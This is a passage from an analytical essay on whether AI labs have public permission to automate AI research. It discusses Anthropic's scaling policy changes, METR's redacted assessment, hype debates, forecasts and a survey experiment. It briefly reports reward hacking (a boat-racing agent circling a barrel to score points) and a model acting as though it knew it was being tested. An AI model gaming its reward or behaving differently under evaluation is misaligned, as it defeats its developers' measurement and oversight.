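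Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave two further reasons: its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and governments had been slow to act on AI safety.

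Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model that could dramatically accelerate top research teams, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. The promise does not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic wrote the new policy to prepare for.

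Anthropic also made a less noticed change to its policy on automated research. The old policy required Anthropic to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. The new policy replaces that threshold with a much higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Even then, the policy recommends an affirmative case to the whole industry but does not require Anthropic to make one. An entry-level researcher is close to OpenAI's "research intern", although OpenAI's system still needs direction. So Anthropic dropped its obligation at roughly this level of ability about six months before OpenAI announced that it was approaching it.

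The people who made this decision all hold roles in Anthropic's own governance. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of the company's governing bodies. By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times.

Williams and Freund came round to a mostly favourable view of the new version. They would rather have a company admit its constraints than leave in place a promise it would break, and they value the risk reports that Anthropic now publishes every three to six months. But Anthropic could withdraw the promise on its own. Outsiders had a standard to hold the company to but no say in whether it stayed, which matters for the question of a mandate. Williams and Freund also point out that if competition is the real obstacle, Anthropic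 should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation. Anthropic partly agrees, since it writes in the policy that third-party governance of all frontier developers is probably the best way to implement its recommendations.

### What outsiders could know

Citizens can try the models labs sell, but a lab's best models may be unreleased. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine its internal data and interview its staff. The investigation took eleven weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR estimated that since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October.

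The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observed that the acceleration is visible only when one counts the internal models. An outsider who carefully followed every public release could have concluded that, apart from one jump, the pace had hardly changed. Dahl's condition of enlightened understanding is hard to meet in such a case, because studying harder would not have helped the outsider.

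Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a discussion of an internal model within 30 days of determining that the model poses significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic itself makes that determination, and the 30 days don't start until it does.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) made the acceleration public, but it reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted material. It also wrote that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so another reader might have drawn different conclusions from it.

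ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a response from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is serious, because full disclosure could increase the risk that citizens would want to know about. But it doesn't rule out showing the evidence to some public officials. Legislators already rely on committees and regulators that read confidential material on the public's behalf.

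The secrecy also makes it harder for the public to judge whether Anthropic has reached its own threshold for automated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, the company gave a central estimate of just under two and said it was "plausible" that the true figure was higher. Anthropic also thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement was defensible. But the threshold is roughly a factor of two, and readers of the public version could not tell how close Anthropic's estimate was to it.

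Ajeya Cotra of METR has since written that the threshold appears to have been crossed. That is uncertain too, because METR's 1.9 compares the past year with the period just before it, while Anthropic's threshold refers to the pace of 2018 to 2024. METR also credits AI with most of the acceleration, which could mean just over half or nearly all of it. If the contributions simply add, AI alone would have raised the pace to somewhere between 1.5 and 1.9 times the earlier rate. Crossing the threshold would require an outside review of any significantly redacted risk report that covered the model, and under the policy Anthropic determines whether the threshold has been crossed.

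There is some reason not to leave this to Anthropic alone. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The staff survey behind the conclusion provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small, and Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate greatly before AI fully automated it. By November, METR was reporting roughly that kind of acceleration.

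METR's November assessment covers only Anthropic, which invited it. What outsiders know about automated research comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies", as CSET's *When AI Builds AI* puts it. (CSET is a policy research centre at Georgetown University.)

Governments can be uninformed too. The Australian government learned only in September 2026 of an AI incident in June that involved its Medicare portal. Governments could hardly supervise the pace of AI if they heard about incidents on their own systems about three months late. The late news concerned how AI systems behaved, and it doesn't prove that anyone concealed the decision to automate research, which OpenAI had announced on a livestream.

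### Whether the labs need permission

Amodei acknowledged in a *60 Minutes* interview in November 2025 that "no one" had elected him or Altman, and said this was one reason he had always argued for regulation. In a Quinnipiac University poll of March 2026, only 5% of Americans thought that AI was being led by people who represent their interests. This doesn't establish that a company needs a mandate to do research. The poll measures whether people feel represented, and many might feel just as unrepresented by the people who run banks or oil companies.

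Companies don't normally need the public's consent to develop a technology. Nobody voted on the transistor or the web, and requiring inventors to persuade a majority first would have stopped many inventions that people now value. Theories of legitimacy are also mostly about institutions that can command people, for example by taxing or imprisoning them, and a lab has no such power.

This defence is hard to apply to automated research because of what the labs themselves say about the risks. The freedom to innovate does not include a freedom to impose serious danger on people who haven't agreed to it, which is why a company needs a licence to run a nuclear plant or sell a new drug. Anthropic has written that recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of losing control of AI, and OpenAI has written that it does not yet know how to achieve it safely. A lab that believes this can't treat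 the work as ordinary product development, though the defence still holds for someone who regards the labs' warnings as hype.

The comparison with nuclear plants also limits what the labs' critics can ask for. A plant's operator needs a licence from a regulator that answers to elected politicians, but doesn't need a referendum. If automated research resembles a nuclear plant, the labs lack a similar licence, which is a modest and familiar requirement.

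Another defence of the labs' decision is that more than a billion people use AI products, most of them by choice. This is good evidence that the public doesn't reject AI as such, and critics who say AI is being forced on an unwilling world should take it seriously. But these customers chose to use a chatbot, not to have AI build its successors, and the models behind much of Anthropic's acceleration weren't for sale, so no customer could have chosen or refused them. People who never use AI could also be harmed if something went wrong, and they can't reduce that risk by not buying AI products.

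The best answer to the legitimacy argument is that elected legislatures can intervene, and some have. The European Union has passed its AI Act, and California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws. Anthropic notes that the Californian and New York laws and the EU's codes of practice require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. According to Williams and Freund, California also requires quarterly reports on those risks. A legislature that regulates an activity without banning it has arguably permitted it on those terms.

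These laws give the labs at most partial permission to automate AI research. They mostly govern how labs assess, manage and report risks, not how fast research should go or how much of it AI should do. The EU adopted its act in 2024 and California passed its law in September 2025, both before OpenAI announced its dates. The share of Anthropic's research led by Claude then went from under 1% to 26% in half a year, which is faster than parliaments usually act. California's legislators also can't authorise anything on behalf of people in Ohio or Kenya.

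The laws do weaken one argument on the other side, that a legislature cannot permit a choice it doesn't know about. That principle is sound, and if a lab had automated its research in secret, a parliament's inaction would not have counted as consent. But any legislator has been able to learn since autumn 2025 that OpenAI intends to build an automated researcher, and since September 2026 that Claude already does part of Anthropic's research. Legislators can't learn from public sources how fast this is going or what is driving it, so they have permitted the project in outline at most. They could demand that information, though, and a legislature that has the power to ask and doesn't use it bears some responsibility for what it doesn't know.

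The US federal government has come closer to an actual decision. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Donald Trump responded to Amodei's call for regulation in September 2026 by dismissing fears about the technology's risks as "a hoax" and rejecting new rules. Trump is an elected president, and voters authorise their leaders to make mistakes, so someone with a democratic mandate has considered the matter. He had the authority to act, but a president who thinks the danger is a hoax has not accepted it on the public's behalf. He has approved AI as the ordinary technology he believes it to be, much as a citizen who expects little from it might, so whether anyone has agreed to the risk remains open.

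In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues against involving more people in more decisions about AI. He thinks most such decisions don't need democratic legitimation. He adds that broad participation would duplicate existing institutions, would take time and money that people have in unequal amounts, and could produce moral errors. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

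Much of Himmelreich's argument is persuasive for the decisions he seems to have in mind, such as how an agency designs software. Polling the public on each of those would be absurd. Automating AI research is a single choice that could affect everybody, and a legislature could vote on it without taking up much of the public's time. His point about duplication also assumes that existing institutions are doing the job, which is doubtful while outsiders depend on what the labs decide to release. His warning about moral error is harder to answer, since an informed public might well choose badly. But that objection applies to democracy in general, and to a company's board as well. His own remedy fits this case rather well. A regulator that could read what Anthropic redacted, and that answered to elected politicians, would meet much of the complaint without asking the public to help run a lab.

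Lazar and Pascal go further and demand a public decision before anyone builds such systems. The main reason to decide that early is that the choice may be irreversible. So far it can still be reversed, and labs paused some of their training in 2026. In the week after OpenAI restricted work on its most advanced model, the number of processors used for that model's class fell by a further 59% in the workloads OpenAI analysed, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop. A lab can therefore restrict one model without slowing its research much overall.

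Competition may make the decision to automate AI research hard to reverse long before the technology does. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a pause by one lab would only change who leads and would not create the missing deliberative process. If so, blaming a single lab for failing to stop is unfair. But the same reasoning means that no lab can claim the public has left the decision to it, because by its own account it isn't free to decide. Only governments acting together could enforce a decision to slow down, and they are also the bodies that citizens can vote out.

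## Jack Clark's call to tell the public, and the charge of hype

Citizens can't sensibly ask their governments to slow AI down, or to leave it alone, if the people who know most about it keep quiet. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, argued that insiders should tell far more people what worries them. A day after he published the argument, the White House's AI adviser accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. If the adviser was right, telling the public would not help give governments the mandate they lack, because citizens would be basing their views on marketing.

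### What Clark asked of insiders

Clark first made the argument in a talk at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) compares humanity to a child afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair, but humanity, he wrote, finds "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

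Some of his reasons came from his own company's tests. Anthropic's newest model at the time, Sonnet 4.5, showed more signs than its predecessors of "situational awareness", meaning that it sometimes behaved as though it knew it was an AI tool. An older reason dated from 2016, when he and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game. Instead of finishing the race, it kept circling the same high-value barrel, crashing and catching fire, because that scored more points. Clark thinks today's language models present the same problem, because developers reward something they can measure and get behaviour they didn't want. AI had also begun to improve "bits of the next AI", and he saw no technical obstacle to much greater abilities.

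Clark told his audience to be honest about what they believed and felt, and to say it beyond conferences and Washington. He said they should then listen, particularly to labour groups, social groups and religious leaders, and spend less time trying to convert people to their own view of how AI might go wrong. He also wanted the public to force the labs to publish data on whatever made people anxious. In his view, people afraid for their jobs should make the labs share economic data, parents should make them monitor mental health and child safety on their platforms, and anyone worried about misaligned systems should make them publish details about misalignment. He added that the rest of the world deserves "a vote over this".

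Telling people what insiders know would serve Dahl's condition of enlightened understanding, and letting people choose what the labs disclose would give them a little control over the agenda. But Clark didn't explain what the vote would be about or who would hold it. Insiders would listen to the public and then "compose some policy solution", so the public wouldn't make the decision. People can also demand data only on dangers they have heard of. In the autumn of 2026, someone who didn't know that Anthropic had unreleased models could not have asked how good they were.

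Clark was also ambivalent about what the public knows. He said that people generally know what is going on, but also that humanity is guaranteed to lose if it believes the creature isn't real. These statements barely allow for a citizen who has listened carefully and remains unconvinced.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist serving as the White House's "AI czar", replied on X on 14 October. He accused Anthropic of pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and of being mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind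 Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, defended the company, and that Amodei rejected the charge and claimed common ground with Vice President JD Vance.

Sacks's quoted remarks are about Anthropic's motives and the effect on start-ups, not about whether Clark's account of AI is true. A warning can be true and sincere even if it is also profitable.

### A call from outside the labs

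Four months later a similar call reached a much larger audience. *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026) compared the moment to February 2020, just before most people took Covid seriously. Matt Shumer runs OthersideAI, which builds writing software on large AI models. He is not an insider, and he wrote that he had almost no influence over what was coming because a few hundred researchers at a handful of companies were shaping the future.

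He described a gap between what the public expected of AI and what it could already do. He told of telling an AI what app he wanted, leaving for four hours and coming back to finished work. He thought most people judged AI by free versions that were more than a year out of date, and that the gap was dangerous "because it's preventing people from preparing".

In the version Fortune published, Shumer recommends only private preparation. He tells readers to pay $20 a month for a better model, use it for an hour a day, build up savings and rethink what they tell their children about careers. He doesn't suggest asking anything of the labs or a legislature. People could follow all of this advice and be much better informed without having authorised anything.

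Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing*, objected to the picture of AI as something a few people do to everyone else. Both work with the Abundance Institute, where Chilson heads AI policy. They argued that AI is like a ballot in a democracy because anyone, not just Shumer, can use it to build whole apps from a few sentences. The comparison doesn't work for the question of a mandate, because building an app with Claude gives nobody a say in how fast Anthropic trains Claude's successor. Their criticism of the tone of Shumer's essay was stronger. Shumer later said he hadn't meant to scare people, and they replied that an essay opening with a deadly pandemic was bound to scare them.

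The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote the most detailed criticism of Shumer's post on X. His *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views* called it "weaponized hype" and pointed out that Shumer gave no data for his claim that AI could write complex apps without errors. Shumer cited METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI can complete, but didn't mention that they require AI to succeed only half the time and cover only coding. He also left out a different METR study, which found that programmers sometimes believe AI has sped them up when it has slowed them down. Marcus added that Shumer had once made apparently exaggerated claims about his own model, and that others could not replicate them.

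Marcus nevertheless agreed that programmers could now leave the newest systems to work alone more than before. So Shumer was right about the direction of change but careless about how reliable the systems were. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* describes how the post divided people online. The post could have been both an ad and a warning, since Shumer sells AI software and ended his advice on choosing a model by inviting readers to follow his account.

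### Whether warnings buy favourable rules

Regulatory capture is when an industry bends its regulator to its own interests. Sacks claims that Anthropic frightens legislators into passing rules that a rich lab can afford and a start-up can't. But the Californian and New York laws on catastrophic risk impose duties on frontier developers, and most start-ups, like Shumer's, build on models that other companies have trained. The burden therefore falls mainly on Anthropic and its closest rivals, though it might deter a company that hoped to join them.

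Amodei has defended Anthropic in the same way. He said the company had supported policies that slow the frontier companies down and favour smaller rivals, according to *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026).

His more ambitious proposals are easier to suspect of self-interest. He supports an AI equivalent of FINRA, the private organisation through which American stockbrokers largely regulate themselves under a federal agency's supervision. A lab could expect some influence over such a body. He also wants the government to be able to block models it considers too risky, which could hurt Anthropic, or help it if rivals' models were blocked more often.

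An article in The New Republic about Amodei's plan compares it to the climate promises of oil companies. Before the 2015 Paris climate talks, major producers announced support for an agreement. Many backed a global carbon tax that nobody had a practical way to introduce, while still lobbying against rules they disliked. By that standard, a lab's general support for regulation is worth little, and its response when a legislature drafts a rule it didn't ask for is more revealing. The article concedes that Amodei may really believe his warnings. It also notes that he and Altman, unlike fossil fuel executives, have been among the most outspoken people about the dangers of their own products.

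The warnings have also hurt Anthropic politically. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) described Sacks's post as the sharpest expression yet of frustration that had been building for months. Anthropic then promised the administration that its AI was not "woke", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. A company trying to capture its regulators would not normally quarrel with the White House, though it might if it expected to gain more from the states.

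Its critics want things from legislators too. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and he was defending the kind of company that venture capitalists make their money from. Chilson and Frazier worry that fear is pushing legislators to restrict AI, and propose "right to compute" laws that would limit their power to do so.

Even if Sacks is right that Anthropic hopes to gain from regulation, elected representatives would still have to pass it, and they could pass a different law from the one Anthropic wanted. His charge is a good reason to keep labs from drafting the rules, but a poor one for their staff to keep quiet about what they know.

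### Whether warnings sell the product

Another group of critics thinks that warnings about AI's power mainly advertise it. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on AI regulation, credits Lee Vinsel with the term "criti-hype", for criticism that depends on the hype it attacks and adds to it. For example, someone who fears that AI will escape its makers' control accepts that it is powerful enough to do so.

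The British magazine Prospect made a similar point after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning in September 2026. Its essay argues that those who promote AI and those who predict doom differ less than people suppose, since both proclaim its awesome power. It quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who laments how the news coverage establishes who counts as an expert. On this account, interviewers listen wide-eyed to people from the industry and either ignore critics or treat them as the token sceptics.

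Clark's "mysterious creature" is a good example of what the scholars Campolo and Crawford call "enchanted determinism", in which people treat AI as both extremely powerful and beyond full human understanding. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) describes this as a kind of hype, and warns that hype can stop policymakers and the public from questioning the future on offer. Amodei came close to this in January 2026, when he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". Like other talk of inevitability, this weakens agenda control even if every risk in the essay is real.

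The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion seventeen days after Amodei published the essay. The article insists this was no coincidence but offers no evidence that the essay influenced any investor. Companies usually negotiate a deal of that size over weeks or months, and investors presumably looked at Anthropic's sales as well.

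The article makes a better argument about Amodei's remedies. He recommended transparency laws, research into how models work, coordination within the industry and progressive taxation, which the article calls reasonable but too mild for someone who believes that AI could destabilise civilisation within a year or two. The writer Derek Thompson put a version of this to Clark. Amodei had said that letting China buy advanced chips was a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Thompson asked why American law should let private companies build AI when it doesn't let them build nuclear weapons. Clark replied that AI is like a factory that makes cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons all at once, and that society has to work out how to govern such factories. That is a fair description of a general technology, but it is much less alarming than Amodei's comparison, and a lab that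 uses the alarming one to get attention should expect people to ask what policy follows from it.

Companies close to a stock-market listing also have reason to soften their warnings. In August 2026 Ma reported that Amodei, who had predicted large job losses, was now calling AI a multiplier of output, and that Altman had changed his message in a similar way. Their companies were both heading for a listing, and Ma noted the timing without claiming that it caused the change.

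If warnings attract investors, it seems odd to tone them down just before selling shares to the public. A critic could answer that private investors like to hear that a product will transform the world, while voters and politicians dislike hearing that it will take jobs. That may well be right, but the hype theory then fits both a company that warns and one that stops warning, so it can't help a citizen work out which warnings are false.

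A warning is harder to explain as advertising when it hurts the person or company giving it. Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic when he gave his warning, and OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. If the labs meant their warnings to win over the public, they have also failed. Amodei agrees that people view AI negatively and calls this a crisis of trust, which he says no marketing campaign can undo.

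But people who give up a job for a belief can still be wrong. Prospect's most useful observation is that journalists tend to assume the people who build a technology know best. Builders know things about their models that nobody else does, but they have no special knowledge of labour markets or of how governments respond to a crisis. Much of what they predict about society depends on those.

### Whether distant dangers crowd out present ones

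The last charge is that talk of superintelligence and extinction distracts from harm that AI already does. *Views on AI aren't binary*, a paper from December 2023, listed several ways talk of extinction can benefit technology companies. It suggested, for instance, that they could appear to welcome regulation while avoiding rules for ordinary systems, and could put off questions about copyright and surveillance. Prospect's list of present harms includes AI-generated rubbish online, the theft of creative work, data centres' energy use and the hidden toll on the people who prepare data. Prospect also quotes Jack Stilgoe, a science-policy scholar at University College London, who fears that regulation built around "a future fantasy" will neglect technology already in use.

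*To Be, Or Not To Be?* gives an example of how this can happen in lawmaking. Senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments would use emotion-recognition software to pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. A law written against that danger would not protect job applicants from employers who use the same kind of software to assess them. It would regulate the software as its sellers describe it rather than as people encounter it. Early drafts of the EU's AI Act similarly focused on mass emotional manipulation, until advocates persuaded the drafters to concentrate on harm that was already happening.

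So the danger is real, but Clark's essay is a poor example of it. He told his colleagues to talk less about self-improving AI, cyberweapons and bioweapons, and he wanted the public to demand data on jobs, mental health and child safety as well as misaligned systems. Shumer wrote mostly about jobs.

Some companies have also found it convenient to focus on AI's current problems. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites the AI critic Timnit Gebru among those who have questioned how much attention existential risk deserves. It also cites Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, who said that current problems deserved our full attention and that he was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Meta was building large models itself and had reason to want legislators to leave future models alone, so anyone who distrusts a warning because a company gains from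 it should also distrust Meta's reassurance.

To prove diversion, critics would have to show that legislators or voters did less about copyright, for example, because they were thinking about extinction. The examples show that lawmakers can aim at the wrong target, but not that attention to one kind of risk leaves less for the other. The emotion-recognition case suggests that advocates can redirect attention.

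### How the forecasts turned out

Blix argues in *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us* that calling something hype is a factual claim. When the claim is about a forecast, anyone can check it once the forecast's date has passed. Blix adds that AI is also a political project, so getting the facts right would not end the argument. It would at least show citizens how far to trust the people making the promises.

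Amodei made an easily checked forecast in March 2025, when he said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. A month later a group that included Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and superintelligence follows within a few years. In early 2026 the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025.

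| Forecast | Made | Later figure | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 at the latest | March 2025 | Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026 | Too fast |
| *AI 2027*: measurable progress during 2025 | April 2025 | About 65% of the predicted pace | Too fast |
| Median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel: AI reaches 3.4-hour software tasks, at 80% success, by the end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed | Probably too slow |

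Amodei was wrong about the date. Eight months after his deadline, Anthropic was reporting that Claude wrote over 80% of its merged code, and the share may well be lower at other companies, since Anthropic has more reason than most to use Claude. But Anthropic also reports that the share was only a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. People who believed Amodei's forecast would have expected the change most of a year or more too early, but they would have been much closer to what happened at Anthropic than people who dismissed it as a sales pitch and expected little change.

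Readers could use the grade for *AI 2027* as a rough correction to similar forecasts. At 65% of the predicted pace, a development that the scenario places twelve months away takes about eighteen and a half. However, the authors graded their own work, and the pace could change.

The Forecasting Research Institute wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress. On this small record, lab leaders and former insiders expect too much too soon, while the wider group of experts expects too little. Citizens therefore can't correct for hype just by replacing the labs' figures with the experts'.

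These forecasts all concern what AI can do, mostly in software, so they are little evidence of whether insiders are right about unemployment or human extinction. Amodei's best-known forecast about jobs, which Shumer repeated, was that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He made it in 2025, so nobody can call it wrong before 2030. Ma's article gives it as half of all white-collar jobs, not just entry-level ones. Amodei now describes AI as a multiplier of output, so it is unclear whether he stands by the forecast.

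The New Republic quotes Clark's prediction that by the end of 2028 there will more likely than not be an AI system that can make a better version of itself, completely autonomously, when someone tells it to. This should be easier to check than some insiders' estimate of a roughly 10% chance of extinction within a decade. Clark's forecast has a date, a rough probability and an event that outsiders could recognise if they had access to the labs. The extinction estimate is harder to check because humanity's survival wouldn't show it was wrong, and nobody would be left to assess it after an extinction.

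### Two scores for one model

A correct number can still mislead, because the person quoting it chooses which number to quote. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation that puts an AI system into unfamiliar interactive environments. Humans can solve every environment. When the foundation introduced the test in March, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%.

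An AI model takes such a test through software called a harness, which gives it information about the environment, carries out the actions it chooses and manages what stays in its working memory. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models. It scored 99.9% with the foundation's Provider Adapter harness, which lets a model use memory-management features that OpenAI designed.

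Both numbers are accurate. The 99.9% score shows what OpenAI's technology can do with OpenAI's own tools. The 62.7% score is the one to use when comparing Astra with another company's model, because the foundation treats it as the like-for-like figure. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.16% in July. Astra's score is about 2.1 times as high in the like-for-like comparison, but using 99.9% makes it look 3.3 times as high.

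OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", meaning that the test has become too easy to measure further progress. This is true with the Provider Adapter harness, but with the Standard harness the model scored 62.7%. A citizen who read only OpenAI's claim might conclude that AI had caught up with people at learning unfamiliar tasks. A sceptic could mislead people in the opposite direction by quoting only the 62.7%, without mentioning that OpenAI's own memory features closed nearly all of the gap to 100%. Neither score shows that Astra is AGI, and the foundation has said that it isn't making that claim.

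Shumer made the same kind of omission. He quoted METR's figures for how long a task AI can complete with a 50% success rate, without explaining that threshold. The figures are much lower for an 80% success rate.

### Telling information from promotion

The two scores also show the value of independent measurement. Because the ARC Prize Foundation ran the tests itself and published both results, The Next Web could report that OpenAI's number came from the harness and not the model. Readers had less information for judging Anthropic's figures on automated research, because Anthropic chose what to count and METR could publish only part of its evidence. Clark's proposal that the public force labs to publish data would produce more figures like Anthropic's unless outsiders could check them.

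Forecasts need a date, a definition and an honest statement of uncertainty. METR gave a confidence interval with its estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic. Amodei gave a range of months for AI-written code, but no probability that he might be wrong altogether, so listeners couldn't tell whether his forecast was a firm expectation or a guess. Clark admitted in his essay that success wasn't certain, but didn't say how likely he thought failure was.

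Citizens also need to hear from experts who disagree, and to learn how many do. Shumer wrote that the debate about whether AI was still improving was over, and that anyone who thought otherwise had not used current models, had an incentive to play them down or was relying on experience from 2024. Some doubters surely fit that description, but a reader who accepted it of all of them would have no reason to listen to Marcus. Reporting the spread of opinion informs citizens better than a debate between one believer and one sceptic. For instance, the wide spread of the expert panel's forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems was more informative than the median.

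Interests are easy to disclose. Clark spoke openly as an Anthropic co-founder, and Shumer told readers early on that he runs an AI company and invests in the field, though he didn't name the companies he had invested in. Fortune printed Chilson and Frazier's affiliations beneath their article. A financial interest doesn't show that a claim is false, but it can help readers decide which claims to check first. That applies to Sacks's investments as much as to Clark's shares.

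Clark invited the public to force the labs to be open, but individual citizens have no means of doing so. A legislature could require a lab that publishes a score to disclose the harness it used, report the range of error and let an outside body repeat the test.

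## An experiment that told people when AI might arrive

Clark and Shumer both assumed that people would react if they learned what insiders expect. Two political scientists, Anil Menon of UC Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University, had already tested part of that assumption. In March 2024 they gave US adults different dates for the arrival of AI that could take their jobs. The date made little difference to how worried people were, and Menon and Zhang found no effect on the policies people wanted.

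### What people read and how they answered

In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), Menon and Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 participants to four groups. Three groups read a text about job losses from "transformative AI", in which experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The text gave the date as 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The fourth group, a control, received no date.

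Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for several policies, including job retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone).

Menon and Zhang report that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for any of these three policies. Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but they didn't want different policies.

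UC Merced's own account, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), describes the result differently. It says shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about their jobs without meaningfully changing when they expected job losses. But it also reports that only the 2060 text raised worry about job loss by a statistically significant amount, so any added anxiety from a nearer date was too small to be sure of.

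The experiment is good evidence against a large effect of the forecast date, but it could easily have missed a small one. If the groups were equal, each had 610 people. By a standard calculation, that gave the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations between two groups, or about a sixth of a point on a five-point scale with a standard deviation of one point. The result also doesn't show that a distant forecast alarms people more than a near one, because two texts can have nearly the same effect even when one just passes the test of statistical significance and the other just fails it.

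### Whether people believed the forecast

Perhaps people didn't believe what they read. UC Merced suggests that the 2060 forecast may have raised worry because it seemed more credible than claims of imminent disruption. Believing the 2026 text in March 2024 meant accepting that AI might replace nurses and teachers in less than three years. Doubting this was reasonable, and by late 2026 AI had not replaced either profession.

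If disbelief explains the result, the experiment is weak evidence of what people would want if they were convinced. In the invented example of a government safeguard, citizens put the probability of transformative AI by 2030 at 10% and would support the safeguard if they put it above 25%. A text that raised their estimate to 12% would not change their policy preferences, even though those preferences depended entirely on the probability.

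Menon and Zhang did not test how much the credibility of expert forecasts affected people's answers, so disbelief is only a possible explanation. People may also have believed the forecast for others but not for themselves. In a Pew survey described in Communications of the ACM, 62% of US adults expected AI to have a major impact on workers over twenty years, but only 28% expected a major impact on them personally.

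### Worry without new demands

Another explanation, which fits the rise in concern across the three groups, is that people took the warning seriously but saw no reason to change their minds about policy. Retraining may seem sensible whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2060. Someone who opposes a basic income because of the taxes it would require has the same objection at either date. An early date could also count against retraining, since a new profession can take years to learn. If some people saw an early date as a reason to hurry and others decided it was too late, their reactions could cancel out in the average.

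Support for the policies didn't change, but it may also have been high to begin with. When Menon and Zhang say that people told of human-level AI within a few years don't "demand new policies", they may be describing some people who already wanted those policies.

Other research makes it less surprising that worry and policy preferences did not change together. A 2022 paper by Zhang is subtitled "Threat of Automation Does Not Change Policy Preferences". *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports a similar result from a climate experiment with 1,654 people. Some read AI-generated letters from a future person or a future child, and others read a factual climate report. The letters had no statistically significant effect on donations or on support for any of eight climate policies. Because the comparison group also read about climate change, the experiment tested the effect of making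 the danger feel closer, much like comparing the 2026 text with the 2060 one.

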